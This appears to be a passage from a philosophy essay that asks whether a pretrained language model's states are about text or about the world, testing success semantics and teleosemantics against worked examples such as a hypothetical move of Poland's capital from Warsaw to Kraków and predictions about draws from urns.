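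We might still want a pass mark for the text as a whole. Gomes and Shyam describe a test in which a model "accepts" a string as part of its language if its average loss on the string is lower than its usual loss on held-out text. But the result reflects the text more than the model's states. A perfect predictor has an average loss of 0.688 per draw on the known urn and almost none on a famous quotation, so a fixed pass mark could count perfect predictions as failures only because the text was hard to predict.

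### Which text the odds describe

So far I have assumed that there is a fact about how often A follows the phrase. This could be the frequency in the training documents. In the example of Australia's capital, a probability of 0.90 for "Canberra" would then be right and any other would be an error. Every update to the weights came from these documents, so they might seem the natural choice on Shea's account.

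But many long strings occur only once in the corpus. If such a string continues with B, then B makes up 100% of its continuations, and a model that gives B a probability of 0.3, because writers usually continue similar strings with A, is wrong. By this standard, the ideal model would have memorised the corpus, and there would be no right prediction for a string that isn't in it.

We could instead use text that people write later. This is closer to how researchers measure success, since the scaling laws, as Gomes and Shyam explain, relate a model's size and training data to its loss on unseen data. It also suits a frozen model, which makes most of its predictions on text outside the corpus. But it makes truth depend on events after training. A model trained on text up to 2018 would probably predict "Astana" after "The capital of Kazakhstan is". Kazakhstan renamed the city Nur-Sultan in 2019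 and changed the name back in 2022. So the state behind the prediction would have become false in 2019 and true again in 2022, without any change in the model.

The remaining option is to judge predictions against the process that produced the documents, of which the corpus is only a sample. A prediction is then wrong when its probabilities differ from those with which that process would continue the text, even if the corpus is unrepresentative. This fits Shea's account better than judging predictions against the documents themselves. A disposition survives training because it lowers the loss on many documents, which it can do because of regularities in how people write. Training on a different sample with the same regularities would have preserved it too.

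It is less clear what the process should include. *When Is Next-Token Prediction Useful?* (2026) distinguishes the full language process, the text-only distribution and the model's own distribution. For the unknown urn, the full process would include the urn on the writer's desk, so the probability of red is either 0.8 or 0.3, depending on which urn it is. Given only the words so far, the probability is 0.55, so a prediction of 0.55 exactly matches the text-only distribution but is wrong about the urn.

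Evidence can even make a perfect text predictor's estimate for the urn less accurate. If the writer has the 30% urn and draws a red ball first, the best prediction moves from 0.55 to 0.664, further from 0.3. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) describes a similar effect in networks trained on sequences of coin tosses. Their loss goes up at first because they infer from a single head or tail that the coin is biased.

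The model's own distribution can't be the standard for success, because the model could never fail to meet it. When a model samples tokens from its own probabilities, those probabilities are exactly the odds for the text it produces, whatever they are.

Tang's discussion of human belief helps us choose between the full process and the text-only distribution. Suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails, and we don't know which. It is reasonable to believe to degree 0.5 that it will land heads, even though the physical probability is 0 or 1. So reasonable confidence needn't match physical probability, but we might say that it should match the probability given all our evidence. Tang objects that the probability of the evidence given itself is always 1, whereas people shouldn't be completely certain of their evidence. This is much less of a problem for a pretrained model, because its evidence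 is the preceding text, which it receives exactly and takes as given when predicting what follows.

The text-only distribution is therefore the most defensible standard for a model that sees only text, but it is not fully defined either. When a sentence has never appeared before, its odds depend on which writers we include and how much weight we give each one. Developers partly decide this when they choose the corpus. If they removed half the novels, A would follow our phrase less often, and a true prediction of 0.7 would become false, even though novelists and lawyers still wrote the same way.

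## The argument that a pretrained model's states are about text

The best standard for a pretrained model's predictions is the odds of each continuation, given the words so far. Those odds are facts about how people write. If success fixes truth conditions, it seems to follow that the model's states are also true or false of what people write:

1. A pretrained model succeeds or fails only at predicting text.
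2. A state's truth condition is whatever would make the behaviour based on that state succeed.
3. Facts about text settle whether a prediction succeeds.
4. So the states of a pretrained model have truth conditions about text.

The first premise comes from Shea's account of success, as Williams applies it to pretraining. The second is Whyte's principle in outline. The third seems obvious, because the loss formula contains only a probability and the token that came next. A woman who believes that Warsaw is the capital of Poland might travel there to hand a petition to the government. Facts about Warsaw settle whether she succeeds, so her belief is about Warsaw, whereas a pretrained model doesn't try to do anything there.

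*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) holds that if language models have implicit beliefs at all, they are beliefs about statistical correlations between tokens in the training data, because developers train models to predict tokens from start to finish. Without Whyte's principle, this is the inference that Millière and Buckner warned against, since what a process selects for doesn't automatically fix what the resulting states are about. Whyte's principle supplies the missing step, but the argument then applies only where accurate prediction is the only kind of success, whereas the 2025 paper extends its claim to models trained further on human feedback.

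### What we ask a bare model

*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) contains an early statement of the view that the model's task is about text. Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, considers the "bare-bones model", the network without the chat software around it. Suppose we give it "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and it continues with "Neil Armstrong". Shanahan writes that, in an important sense, we haven't asked who first walked on the Moon, but which words are most likely to follow that sequence in the public corpus of English text.

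He says the same about "Twinkle twinkle", which the model continues with "little star", and "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to", which it continues with "the Shire". These cases are very different for a human reader, because Armstrong's walk is a fact about the physical world, Frodo's return is a fact about Tolkien's fictional one, and the only fact about the little star is that those words occur in the rhyme. The bare model does the same thing in all three cases.

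This uniformity fits the corpus-directed reading, because a single kind of truth condition covers the Moon, the Shire and the star. But it isn't decisive, because people also have beliefs about the Shire, and we readily say those are about what happens in a novel while their beliefs about Armstrong are about a man.

Shanahan's other example uses the words "The country to the south of Rwanda is". He allows that a model might in some sense know that "Burundi" is likely to come next, but says that this is not the same as knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. The rhyme shows the difference. Someone can know that "little" tends to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", but the words "Twinkle, twinkle, little" don't make a claim that anyone could know to be true.

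Knowing the geography of Burundi is different from knowing which words are likely in a sentence about it, but it doesn't follow that a model can have only the knowledge about words. A person who knows the geography can predict the sentence too. Shanahan argues that the bare model cannot know the geography because it has no access to anything outside text against which to compare its words. He infers that its internal mechanisms cannot in themselves be sensitive to whether the predicted words are true.

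In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) rejects the idea that he had reduced language models to next-token predictors, and explains that he should have said that many intelligent tasks can be "cast as" next-token prediction, not reduced to it. His subject was when the word "belief" is appropriate. He thinks the word is misleading for a completely passive function from tokens to probabilities, because our idea of belief is bound up with behaviour, and increasingly appropriate for systems that can look things up, see or move around. This objection applies to beliefs about text as much as to beliefs about Burundi, so anyone who uses success semantics to show that a pretrained model's states are about text has to count assigning probabilities as behaviour.

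### Warsaw and Kraków

We can test the premise that facts about text settle success with a case in which the text does not match the world. Williams imagines that Poland officially moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków. Nobody retrains the model, and the news spreads slowly enough that most people go on completing "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". The model's answer "Warsaw" is now a failure if its task is to identify the capital, but still a success if its task is to predict the most likely next token.

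We can put numbers on this. Suppose that 95% of writers continue the sentence with "Warsaw" and the other 5% continue it with "Kraków". An internal state that I'll call the Warsaw state leads the model to give "Warsaw" a probability of 0.90 and "Kraków" 0.02, with the rest spread over other tokens. Its average loss is

0.95 × (−ln 0.90) + 0.05 × (−ln 0.02) ≈ 0.30

The Kraków state reverses the two probabilities, and its average loss is

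0.95 × (−ln 0.02) + 0.05 × (−ln 0.90) ≈ 3.72

The location of the government appears in neither calculation. If we vary it independently of what people write, we get four combinations:

| Actual capital | What 95% of writers put | Average loss, Warsaw state | Average loss, Kraków state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | Warsaw | 0.30 | 3.72 |
| Kraków | Warsaw | 0.30 | 3.72 |
| Warsaw | Kraków | 3.72 | 0.30 |
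| Kraków | Kraków | 3.72 | 0.30 |

To apply Whyte's formula, we let low average loss stand in for the fulfilled desire and treat assigning the probabilities as the action. We then look for the condition that guarantees a low loss for the Warsaw state.

If writers overwhelmingly put "Warsaw", the loss is guaranteed to be low, whether or not Warsaw is the capital. The loss is 0.30 if the capital has moved and most writers haven't noticed, but 3.72 if Warsaw is the capital and most writers put "Kraków". By Whyte's formula, the Warsaw state's truth condition is therefore that writers overwhelmingly put "Warsaw".

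Ramsey's "if and only if" makes the condition more exact. Suppose that without the Warsaw state the model would give the two cities 0.46 each. The state lowers the average loss if and only if more than about 82% of writers put "Warsaw". If that share is 95% on the day of the move and falls by five percentage points a month, the Warsaw state stays true for more than two months after the government leaves and becomes false during the third. A person who still believed that Warsaw was the capital would have been wrong from the first day.

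The argument gives the four combinations equal weight because Whyte's principle requires a guarantee, and something that holds only in the usual cases isn't one. This may seem unfair, since people usually know where capitals are, and most writers hardly ever put "Kraków" while the capital is Warsaw. The argument therefore depends heavily on how strictly we read "guarantee".

### Whether pretraining registers falsehood

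Williams grants that likely continuations correlate with true ones, at least if the training data are large and good enough. But he argues that the causally relevant factor in each update is the probability of words given the words before them. If the most likely continuation is false, incoherent or inconsistent, the training procedure "would not register this", and nothing would select against the disposition to produce it.

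The arithmetic of the updates supports this. After the move, each document with "Warsaw" pushes that token's score up with a strength of 0.10, and each document with "Kraków" pushes it down with a strength of 0.90. The average over all the documents is an upward push of 0.05, which is the share of writers who put "Warsaw" (0.95) minus the probability the model gave it (0.90). The average push on "Kraków" is 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03. Both averages would be zero when the model's probabilities reached 0.95 and 0.05, regardless of where the government was.

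False statements affect the loss indirectly. Other writers contradict them, newspapers print corrections, and characters in a novel may laugh at someone who names the wrong capital. A model that anticipates these reactions will have a lower loss. So Williams's claim is best understood as being about falsehood itself, apart from how people react to it. An error that nobody ever notices adds nothing to the model's loss, and a truth that nobody believes adds as much as any other unexpected word.

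Shea's test for what a frog is trying to catch supports the same conclusion, because it asks which property of the past successes kept the disposition going. Suppose that "Warsaw" was both true and frequent during training. If it had been false and equally frequent, training would have strengthened it just as much, and if it had been true and rare, training would have pushed its probability down. The property that did the work was its frequency. (One can reply that it was frequent because it was true, and so that even success measured on text might give a state a truth condition about Poland.)

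On this view, the model would lack a function directed at Warsaw itself, one that representing Warsaw helps it to fulfil. The problem isn't that its only connection to the world is through other people's words. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* points out that we are connected to many of the things we can talk about in the same way.

### Can truth guarantee success?

Critics of success semantics argue that the truth of a person's belief never guarantees success. If they are right, the argument about the Warsaw state relies on a principle that fails even for people.

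One reason is that people act on many beliefs at once. Simon Blackburn, whom Nanay quotes, writes that an agent who gets one fact right may still have "an indefinite amount of rubbish in her head". A model can also have a correct state alongside mistaken ones. Suppose that the Warsaw state is active, but another state wrongly represents the passage as being about the sixteenth century, when Polish kings lived in Kraków. The model might then predict "Kraków" and have a high loss, even though nothing was wrong with the Warsaw state.

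The standard reply uses the method of simultaneous equations, which looks for a state's constant contribution across many combinations of states. The Warsaw state helps the model predict an encyclopedia entry when combined with one set of states. It helps predict that ministers in a news report will fly home to Warsaw when combined with a second set, and where an advertisement for civil service jobs is likely to be set when combined with a third.

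The method also deals with lucky successes. González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, gives the example of someone who wrongly thinks that the four o'clock train leaves at five, but catches it anyway because their watch is an hour fast. A model's errors can cancel in the same way, but they won't keep cancelling over many combinations.

This reply works for a pretrained model, but it changes the corpus-directed reading. The Warsaw state's truth condition can no longer be a fact about one phrase, because the state also has to help with predictions about the ministers and the job advertisement. It must be something like the fact that writers generally treat Warsaw as the capital. "Warsaw is the capital" would be a much simpler solution to the equations, but not an exact one, because all the predictions would keep succeeding for a while after the capital moved.

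### Unforeseen obstacles

Someone whose beliefs are all true may still fail because of an obstacle they don't know about. Brandom and Blackburn both raise this objection. In Nanay's example, a person is right about which cupboard holds the cookies and how to get to it, but doesn't know that it is locked. In González de Prado Salas's, a person rightly believes that they poured water into a flask, but doesn't know that the flask has a hole in it. Brandom argues that there are indefinitely many such possible obstacles, so it is implausible that people have a belief about each of them.

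Whyte's answer is that anyone who acts also has a "no-impediment belief", a belief that nothing stands in the way. The person at the cupboard then had a false belief after all. Nanay replies with a dilemma about what such beliefs are:

- They might be beliefs that we need in order to be motivated to act. But to go to the cupboard we need only *not* believe that something will stop us, which is different from believing that nothing will. At most we have to think that we have a chance. The truth of that thought guarantees only a chance.
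- They might be whatever beliefs would, if true, complete the guarantee. Then true beliefs do guarantee success, but only because we have defined one of them as the belief that makes up the difference. Brandom makes a similar charge of triviality.

Jérôme Dokic and Pascal Engel suggested instead that the relevant knowledge is implicit. Someone who drinks from the flask is in a position to know that it had no hole and that the cap wasn't stuck, even if neither thought crossed their mind. González de Prado Salas objects that this covers only successful actions. To save the principle, we would need to show that the person whose flask leaked had a false belief, but their failure doesn't put them in a position to conclude that the flask was sound.

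Obstacles are much less of a problem for a pretrained model, provided that its truth conditions are about text. Once the model has assigned its probabilities, its average loss follows by arithmetic from the share of writers who put each token, so nothing like the locked cupboard can intervene. Suppose the Warsaw state is true when about 95% of writers put "Warsaw". If that state and the other relevant states are true, the average loss must be low. A writer may still make a joke or a typing error on a single occasion, so the guarantee holds only for the average. The corpus-directed reading thus provides the strict connection between truth and success that Whyte couldn't get for people.

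But the objection also helps the world-directed reading. Suppose that the model has the Kraków state after the capital has moved, and that its loss is 3.72 because most writers haven't heard the news. A defender of that reading can say that the state is true and that the writers' ignorance is an obstacle, like the lock on the cupboard. The lock doesn't show that the belief was never about cookies, and the defender can argue that the writers' ignorance likewise doesn't show that the state was never about Kraków.

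A defender of the corpus-directed reading could insist that truth must strictly guarantee success. That requirement would mean that the state is not about Kraków, but it would also mean that the beliefs Whyte designed the theory for are not about cookies and water.

Adding a no-impediment state would not help the world-directed side. The full truth condition would then be that Kraków is the capital and nothing stops writers from recording it. But a model assigns probabilities to any text we give it, so it needs no assurance about obstacles before it "acts", and we have no independent reason to think that it has such a state. If we define the state as whatever completes the guarantee of a low loss, almost any content will do. For example, "Kraków has a castle, and nothing stops writers from calling the city with that castle the capital" also guarantees a low loss.

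### When truth only makes success more likely

Nanay concludes that we should give up the guarantee. On his weaker view, correct representations are more likely to guide our actions well, and incorrect ones to guide them badly. He applies this only to what he calls pragmatic representations, not to beliefs. Pragmatic representations immediately precede an action and represent the properties that matter for performing it. The nearest counterpart in a language model is probably the vector after the last layer, from which the network computes its next-token probabilities. That vector is also the state that most naturally has a truth condition about tokens.

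If we extend the idea to a model's other states anyway, a correct state has to make a low loss more likely. Raising the chance of the right token isn't enough, because an overconfident state can do that and still have a higher average loss. If the model picked tokens at random according to its probabilities, a state that gave "Warsaw" 0.999 and "Kraków" 0.0001 would match the writer 94.9% of the time, compared with 85.6% for the Warsaw state, but its average loss would be 0.46 instead of 0.30.

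On that understanding, a truth condition about the world passes Nanay's test easily. Suppose the chance that most writers put "Warsaw" is 99% if Warsaw is the capital and 10% if Kraków is, since writers may not yet have learned of the change. The expected loss of the Warsaw state is then 0.33 if Warsaw is the capital and 3.38 if Kraków is.

The weaker principle therefore allows the truth condition to involve Poland, but it also allows far too many other conditions. The Warsaw state is also more likely to succeed if the Polish parliament meets in Warsaw, or if foreign embassies are there. We need some way to choose between these conditions.

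We could choose the condition that makes the most difference to success. This favours the corpus-directed reading. The loss is 0.30 if most writers put "Warsaw" and 3.72 if most put "Kraków", which is a wider gap than between 0.33 if the government sits in Warsaw and 3.38 if it sits in Kraków. Once we know what writers put, we also learn nothing more about the loss from where the government sits.

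But the same rule gives absurd results for people. Whether someone quenches their thirst from a flask depends most on whether something drinkable reaches their mouth. Once we know that it does, it no longer matters whether the flask held water. Yet the belief that led them to drink was about water in the flask, not about what would reach their mouth.

For a person, we can explain why the rule is wrong. The belief that there is water in the flask could also lead them to water a plant or put out a small fire, and these successes have the presence of water in common. A pretrained model has only one aim, so it has no other kinds of success that would give its states a truth condition about something other than the text. The corpus-directed argument is therefore considerably stronger for a pretrained model than a parallel argument would be for a person, even under Nanay's weaker principle.

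Perhaps no such principle is tenable. González de Prado Salas argues that unforeseen obstacles undermine Whyte's, Nanay's and Blackburn's versions. If none is tenable, the corpus-directed reading needs support from another theory.

### The challenge from teleosemantics

The obvious alternative is teleosemantics, the family of theories on which a state represents whatever selection has given it the function of representing. Shea's account of success belongs to this tradition. On these theories, a state can have the function of tracking something even if it often fails to, just as sperm have the function of fertilising eggs although few do. One can then make the argument about text without claiming that truth guarantees success.

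*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that the activation vectors and features of pretrained models represent co-occurrence statistics, meaning which words appear together and how often. Researchers often rely on teleosemantics when they attribute representations of the world to language models. The paper contends that they have paid too little attention to what the theory requires of a model's selection history, and that current models face significant difficulties in meeting that requirement. On its account, fine-tuning then redirects the pretrained model's representations towards human beliefs, as people express them in text and in their annotations of a model's outputs.

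The claim about fine-tuning differs from Williams's view that training on human ratings can give a model tasks that involve tracking the truth. Suppose that the raters haven't heard about the move to Kraków. They mark "Kraków" as a mistake, and training strengthens "Warsaw". When they do hear, they start to mark "Warsaw" as a mistake, perhaps long before most texts have changed. The ratings follow the raters' beliefs, not what most writers put or where the capital is. Usually the raters are right, and then the truth helps to explain their ratings, as Williams says. But the case that a fine-tuned model represents the world depends on treating the raters' beliefs as a means of tracking the facts, and the corpus-directed argument rules out treating writers' beliefs that way.

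"Co-occurrence statistics" is too narrow a description of what pretraining selects for, at least if it means counts of which words appear together. In the unknown urn example, the best probability for a second red ball was 0.664. A model has to reach that figure by combining the writer's explanation with the first draw, and the corpus need not contain any phrase with exactly that frequency. If a pretrained model's states are about text, they must be about the odds of continuations that may never have appeared.

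The 2026 paper also argues that a system can be competent about the world without having states directed at it, at least where understanding is concerned. This would remove a common reason for rejecting the corpus-directed reading, which is that models answer geography questions too well for their states to be only about words. If the paper is right, good answers about Poland are compatible with either reading.

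Those who apply teleosemantics to language models disagree about the models' history. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that at least some language models meet the conditions for representing the world, and that the models' outputs have meaning of their own. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* reports that their argument relies partly on training with human feedback, which requires models to match their outputs to the state of the world. They also suggest that a model might acquire functions involving the world from the text in its prompt, without a change to its weights.

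Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, doubts that teleosemantics explains much about language models. The theory became credible by explaining animals without language, whose states evolved for tasks such as feeding and fleeing. On Cojocariu's view, language models were selected to produce adequate language, and any connection they have to the world comes from human raters. If this is right, it weakens the other 2026 paper's conclusion as well as Coelho Mollo and Millière's, since a theory that loses its explanatory force for language models can't show that their states represent statistics either.

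### Text that the makers consider appropriate

Another argument that language models are about text starts from scientific models and maps instead of minds. In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant asks what a language model represents in the sense that a map of Lisbon represents Lisbon. Someone who uses that map to get around Brussels is misusing it, and it is still a map of Lisbon. Ruyant infers that norms of appropriate use, rather than users' intentions, determine what a map or model represents.

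Given these norms, Ruyant holds, language models represent language and not the world directly. If a model continues "Venus is a" with "planet", the output stands for the English word and not for a type of astronomical object. Ruyant gives three reasons:

- Tokens are often only parts of words. Some models split "undesired" into "und", "es" and "ired", and these fragments don't correspond to parts of anything in the world.
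- Developers train the models on texts. We naturally take an algorithm trained on data about molecules to represent molecules, so we should take one trained on texts to represent something linguistic.
- Their makers call them models of language, and they learn very differently from people who use language to represent the world.

Ruyant admits that these reasons are debatable. The argument from tokens seems weakest, because the word "Warsaw" refers to the city even though its letters aren't parts of the city. As for the training data, a network trained on thermometer readings would naturally seem to represent temperature, although its data are the heights of columns of mercury. The name is a reasonable guide to what developers intended, but success semantics is supposed to explain what a state is about without relying on anyone's intentions.

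Ruyant concludes that a language model represents a class of appropriate texts that its makers have constructed, first by cleaning the data and then, much more specifically, by fine-tuning. He rejects the idea that it represents the structure of a natural language such as English. Models also contain a great deal that has nothing to do with the rules of a language, like the fact that astronomers removed Pluto from the list of planets in 2006. The training data isn't a neutral sample of the language either, because developers remove duplicated paragraphs, texts that contain blacklisted words and texts of "low quality", which they identify automatically by comparison with trusted sources such as Wikipedia.

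This differs from saying that a model represents the statistics of its corpus. Suppose that after the move to Kraków, Wikipedia updates its article within the hour but most other sites are slow to follow. If Wikipedia sets the standard of appropriateness, "Kraków" is the appropriate continuation, even though 95% of the documents have "Warsaw". The Warsaw state would then have low loss and still misrepresent the text that the makers want. On Ruyant's view, a model can be wrong in this way because its makers may fail to build what they intended.

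Success semantics can't accept this as the truth condition of a pretrained model's state. The makers' preferences affect the loss only through their choice of documents, and once they have assembled the corpus, the updates depend on its contents. Preferences that left no trace in the documents couldn't have stabilised any of the model's dispositions. Ruyant is also writing about what people can properly use a whole model to learn about, and a map can represent Lisbon without having internal states.

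## How the same success could give states about the world

The corpus-directed argument relies on the premise that facts about text settle whether a prediction succeeds. They do, since a successful prediction is one that gave a high probability to the token the writer used. But Whyte's principle concerns what brings success about, which is usually different from what success consists in. Ramsey's chicken succeeds by staying well, which is a fact about its body. Its belief is still about caterpillars, because poison in a caterpillar would make it ill.

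Williams describes a similar case in rats. Certain cells in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation, each become most active when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. On several models of how rats plan, the brain runs this network "offline" to find the shortest route to a goal. The rat succeeds by reaching the goal, but the cells represent all the places on the way.

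So even if all of a model's successes are matches with text, they could still depend on a fact that the text describes. For example, most writers name Warsaw as Poland's capital because the Polish government sits there. On the world-directed reading, the Warsaw state is about the government, and the writers are a link between the government and the low loss, much as digestion is a link between the caterpillar and the illness.

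### Conditions nearer than the text

An obvious objection is that success depends more directly on what writers put than on the government, and that what writers put predicts success more exactly. When the two differed in the Kraków example, the loss depended on what writers put. But whether the chicken falls ill can also differ from whether its food is poisonous. A chicken that has swallowed clay that soaks up poison could eat poisonous food without falling ill, and one with a gut infection would fall ill after any meal.

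| Caterpillar | Chicken's gut | Effect of eating it | Avoiding it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisonous | Normal | Illness | Useful |
| Poisonous | Full of clay | Nourishment | A missed meal |
| Harmless | Normal | Nourishment | A missed meal |
| Harmless | Infected | Illness | Useful |

Whether avoidance is useful matches the effect of eating in all four rows, but it matches the presence of poison in only two. By the reasoning that made the Warsaw state about writers, the chicken's belief would be about its own gut chemistry, which is an awkward result for the example from which the theory grew.

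In the case of the flask of water, we could reject the nearer condition because people have many uses for water. The chicken has only one use for a caterpillar, so this defence isn't available. Either a creature with a single relevant aim can have beliefs about things further off than its own success, or Ramsey was wrong about the chicken. Someone might accept that he was wrong, and take the chicken's state to mean only that eating this would make it ill. ("Poisonous" doesn't mean much more than that anyway.)

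But anyone who insists on the nearest condition also has to give up the corpus-directed reading. The training program calculates the loss from a file of numbered tokens. If a software fault had replaced "Warsaw" with "Kraków" throughout that file, the program would have calculated the loss from "Kraków", whatever the writers had written. So on the strictest view, the Warsaw state is about a file on the developers' computers.

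But a disposition survives training because it uses regularities in how people write, and any one file is only a sample of that writing. This is a reason to look past the nearest condition to whatever explains a whole pattern of successes. It isn't obvious that we should stop at the writers, because the way people write about Poland has an explanation too.

Williams's point about falsehood implies that training would have strengthened "Warsaw" just as much if it had been false and equally frequent. Similarly, the chicken would have learned to avoid the caterpillars if they had been harmless and an infection had made it ill each time it ate one. If the chicken's belief can still be about poison, the similar fact about "Warsaw" can't by itself prevent the model's state from being about Poland.

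### Frogs, toads and urns

Shea's frog snaps at small black flying things but succeeds only when it catches food. Williams says the habit might have been sustained because these things were mostly flies or because they were mostly nutritious. A moth would do the frog as much good as a fly, so being a fly seems to matter only because flies are nutritious. Similarly, truth seems to contribute to a pretrained model's success only because true statements are common in text. On this comparison, the Warsaw state is about what is common in text. Still, the frog's state is about a nutritious object in the air in front of it, rather than the nearest condition, a change in its stomach.

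Theories that appeal to selection don't all treat such animals alike. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, summarise Karen Neander's account of toads, whose perceptual states respond to small, dark, moving objects. Toads evolved these states because they helped with catching flies, but on Neander's account the states represent small, dark, moving objects because their function is to respond reliably to them. On this approach, a pretrained model's states might be about the words it has already read, since nothing else triggers them. The Warsaw state would then represent that the passage has brought up the capital of Poland. Success semantics can't adopt this answer, because it derives truth conditions from what makes behaviour succeed, not from what triggers a state.

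A fly causes both the dark speck on the frog's retina and the meal in its stomach, which is why responding to specks leads to meals. The choice between flies and nutrition leaves out this common cause.

The unknown urn, which holds either 80% or 30% red balls, has the same structure. A red ball on the first draw is evidence that it is the 80% urn, so it raises the probability of red on the second draw, even though the first draw doesn't affect the second. If we already knew which urn the writer had, we could learn nothing about the second draw from the first.

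Suppose that after many draws a model is in a state that leads it to give "red" a probability of 0.80. A different state would lead it to give 0.30. The average losses on later draws under each state are as follows.

| Writer's urn | Loss with the 0.80 state | Loss with the 0.30 state |
|---|---|---|
| 80% red | 0.500 | 1.035 |
| 30% red | 1.194 | 0.611 |

The 0.80 state does better than its rival if and only if the writer has the 80% urn, so Ramsey's formula gives it a truth condition about the urn. A defender of the corpus-directed reading can answer that the state is about how often "red" will appear in the record, which would be a better guide than the urn's contents if the writer made mistakes. But we can't explain why early draws are a guide to later ones without mentioning the urn. "Warsaw" is different because writers copy one another, which can keep the word common for a while independently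 of facts about Poland.

An example of Dennis Stampe's, which Goldstein and Levinstein also mention, complicates the argument from common causes. A fall in air pressure lowers the reading on a barometer and later brings a storm. The reading represents the storm, although it neither causes the storm nor results from it. If the model's state corresponds to the reading, the urn to the air pressure, and the rest of the text to the storm, then the state could be about the text after all. A barometer can also represent the pressure itself, which is how a physicist uses it. But a pretrained model is like a sailor who uses a barometer to avoid storms, because it uses its states only to predict what comes next.

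### A speaker who is bad at geography

Williams suggests how a model could use facts about the world only to predict text. Suppose the text so far seems to come from someone who knows little geography. A model might start from a representation of a country's real capital and then shift its prediction to a wrong city, because such a person would probably name one. The model would still succeed by giving a high probability to the token that actually comes next, even when that token names the wrong city.

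The urn example shows how the two steps could work together. Suppose the writer has poor colour vision and records a quarter of the red balls as some other colour. The best probability for "red" is then 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60 with the urn that is 80% red and 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225 with the urn that is 30% red, compared with 0.80 and 0.30 for a writer who records every colour correctly. A model could learn these four predictions separately, or it could have one state for the urn and another for the writer's eyesight, and combine them.

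With 200 countries and ten kinds of speaker, a model that represented each country and each kind of speaker once, then combined them, would need about 210 states. One that treated every pairing separately would need 2,000, and the gap grows with the number of cases. Combining them works only if people's mistakes follow some rule, such as naming a country's best-known city. Williams suggests that "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja".

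In a model of this kind, the state for the capital works more like a belief. It combines with different speaker states to produce different predictions, just as a belief combines with different desires to produce different actions. In a quiz transcript, a contestant might say that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and the host might reply that it is Canberra. The Canberra state helps to predict both remarks. Its truth condition can't be that "Canberra" comes next, because it also contributes to successful predictions of "Sydney".

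In all these cases, the state might contribute the fact that Canberra is the capital. The corpus-directed alternative is that it contributes the fact that well-informed writers put "Canberra". If "well-informed" means being right about capitals, this condition already includes the fact it was supposed to replace. If it means writing for an encyclopedia or hosting a quiz, the condition is purely about text. It also matches predictive success more exactly, because if the capital changed, predicting "Canberra" would still give a low loss until editors updated the encyclopedias.

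Another candidate is what writers *believe*. The belief that Warsaw is the capital explains why people put "Warsaw" in encyclopedias, news reports and job advertisements, and why most keep doing so for months after the government has moved. This condition fits the model's successes about as well as the textual one does, and it is much simpler to state. But it is a fact about neither the text nor what the text describes. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in a 2026 restatement of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, raise the possibility that language models have contents that don't match human concepts, because what counts as success for them is different. "City that writers take to be the capital" might be a mild example of such content.

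Writers' beliefs can't explain every successful prediction, though. Automatic weather stations publish long lists of temperatures that nobody has beliefs about. A model that predicts them well must use regularities in the weather, or in the readings the weather causes.

Williams doesn't claim that real models work as he describes. A model might instead rely directly on statistical links between words such as "Poland" and "Warsaw", without any intermediate step that has the function of matching real capitals. He frames this in terms of structural correspondence, in which relations among a system's internal states mirror relations among things outside it, as relations among a rat's place cells mirror relations among places. Such correspondences are far too common for all of them to be representations. Distances among patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to mirror distances among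 asteroids in another galaxy, but the asteroids would have nothing to do with how the frog catches flies. To count as representation, a correspondence must be exploited, meaning that the system uses it and it explains why the system succeeds.

Even a close match with the world may therefore be a by-product of exploiting patterns in text. If a model's vectors for colour words match the similarities among colours, the model may be exploiting patterns in how people use "turquoise" and "navy", and the vectors may match the colours only because those patterns do. The bad-geography case shows that a text-only task doesn't rule out a model's exploiting a correspondence with the world, but it gives no reason to think that any particular model does so.

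### Whether pretraining can select for the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for a state to represent something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, perhaps through a long, indirect chain, and evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because carrying this information helped the system. They call the resulting connection "referential grounding". Cojocariu thinks their solution fails but agrees that this is the kind of grounding that matters for language models, rather than, for example, links between words and sensory images or between one word and another.

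Coelho Mollo and Millière have a good case for the first condition. Even the form of a text can reflect the world, since people tend to narrate events in the order in which they happened. Coelho Mollo and Millière's example is "veni, vidi, vici" ("I came, I saw, I conquered"). They also point out that people can depend on other people's words to think about something, since most have never been near enriched uranium but can still think about it. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly argue that cats cause text about cats, which in turn causes activity in a model.

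Williams sees a difficulty for theories that rely on such chains, because people often write about things that are absent, past, merely possible or made up. The word "coconut" is poor evidence of a coconut nearby. This is a good objection to the idea that a word carries information about the writer's surroundings, but it is weaker for stable facts, since both novels and history books usually place the Polish government in Warsaw.

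The selection condition is harder for a pretrained model to meet. In the 2023 version of the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguished a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from ultimate functions that it might serve by doing so, such as describing the world accurately. They considered the proximate function inadequate for referential grounding because its standards of success lie within language, so they relied on human feedback and prompts. The 2026 restatement still presents fine-tuning as the most straightforward case, but tentatively adds that training on text prediction alone may sometimes be enough, most plausibly in formally constrained domains such as board games, where tracking the board helps a model predict the next move.

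Board games are a promising case because the next move depends heavily on the position and little on writers' habits. A capture affects the moves that follow immediately, whereas news can take months to affect what people write. But it isn't clear that a state about the board is about the world rather than the text. The position follows from the list of moves so far, so "there is a black disc on F5" is equivalent to a complicated statement about the preceding text. Goldstein and Levinstein also observe that the rules of the board game Othello are "essentially a kind of language", in which some moves are grammatical and others are not. Where a program generates the games and there is no physical board, there may be no difference between a state about the board and a state about the text.

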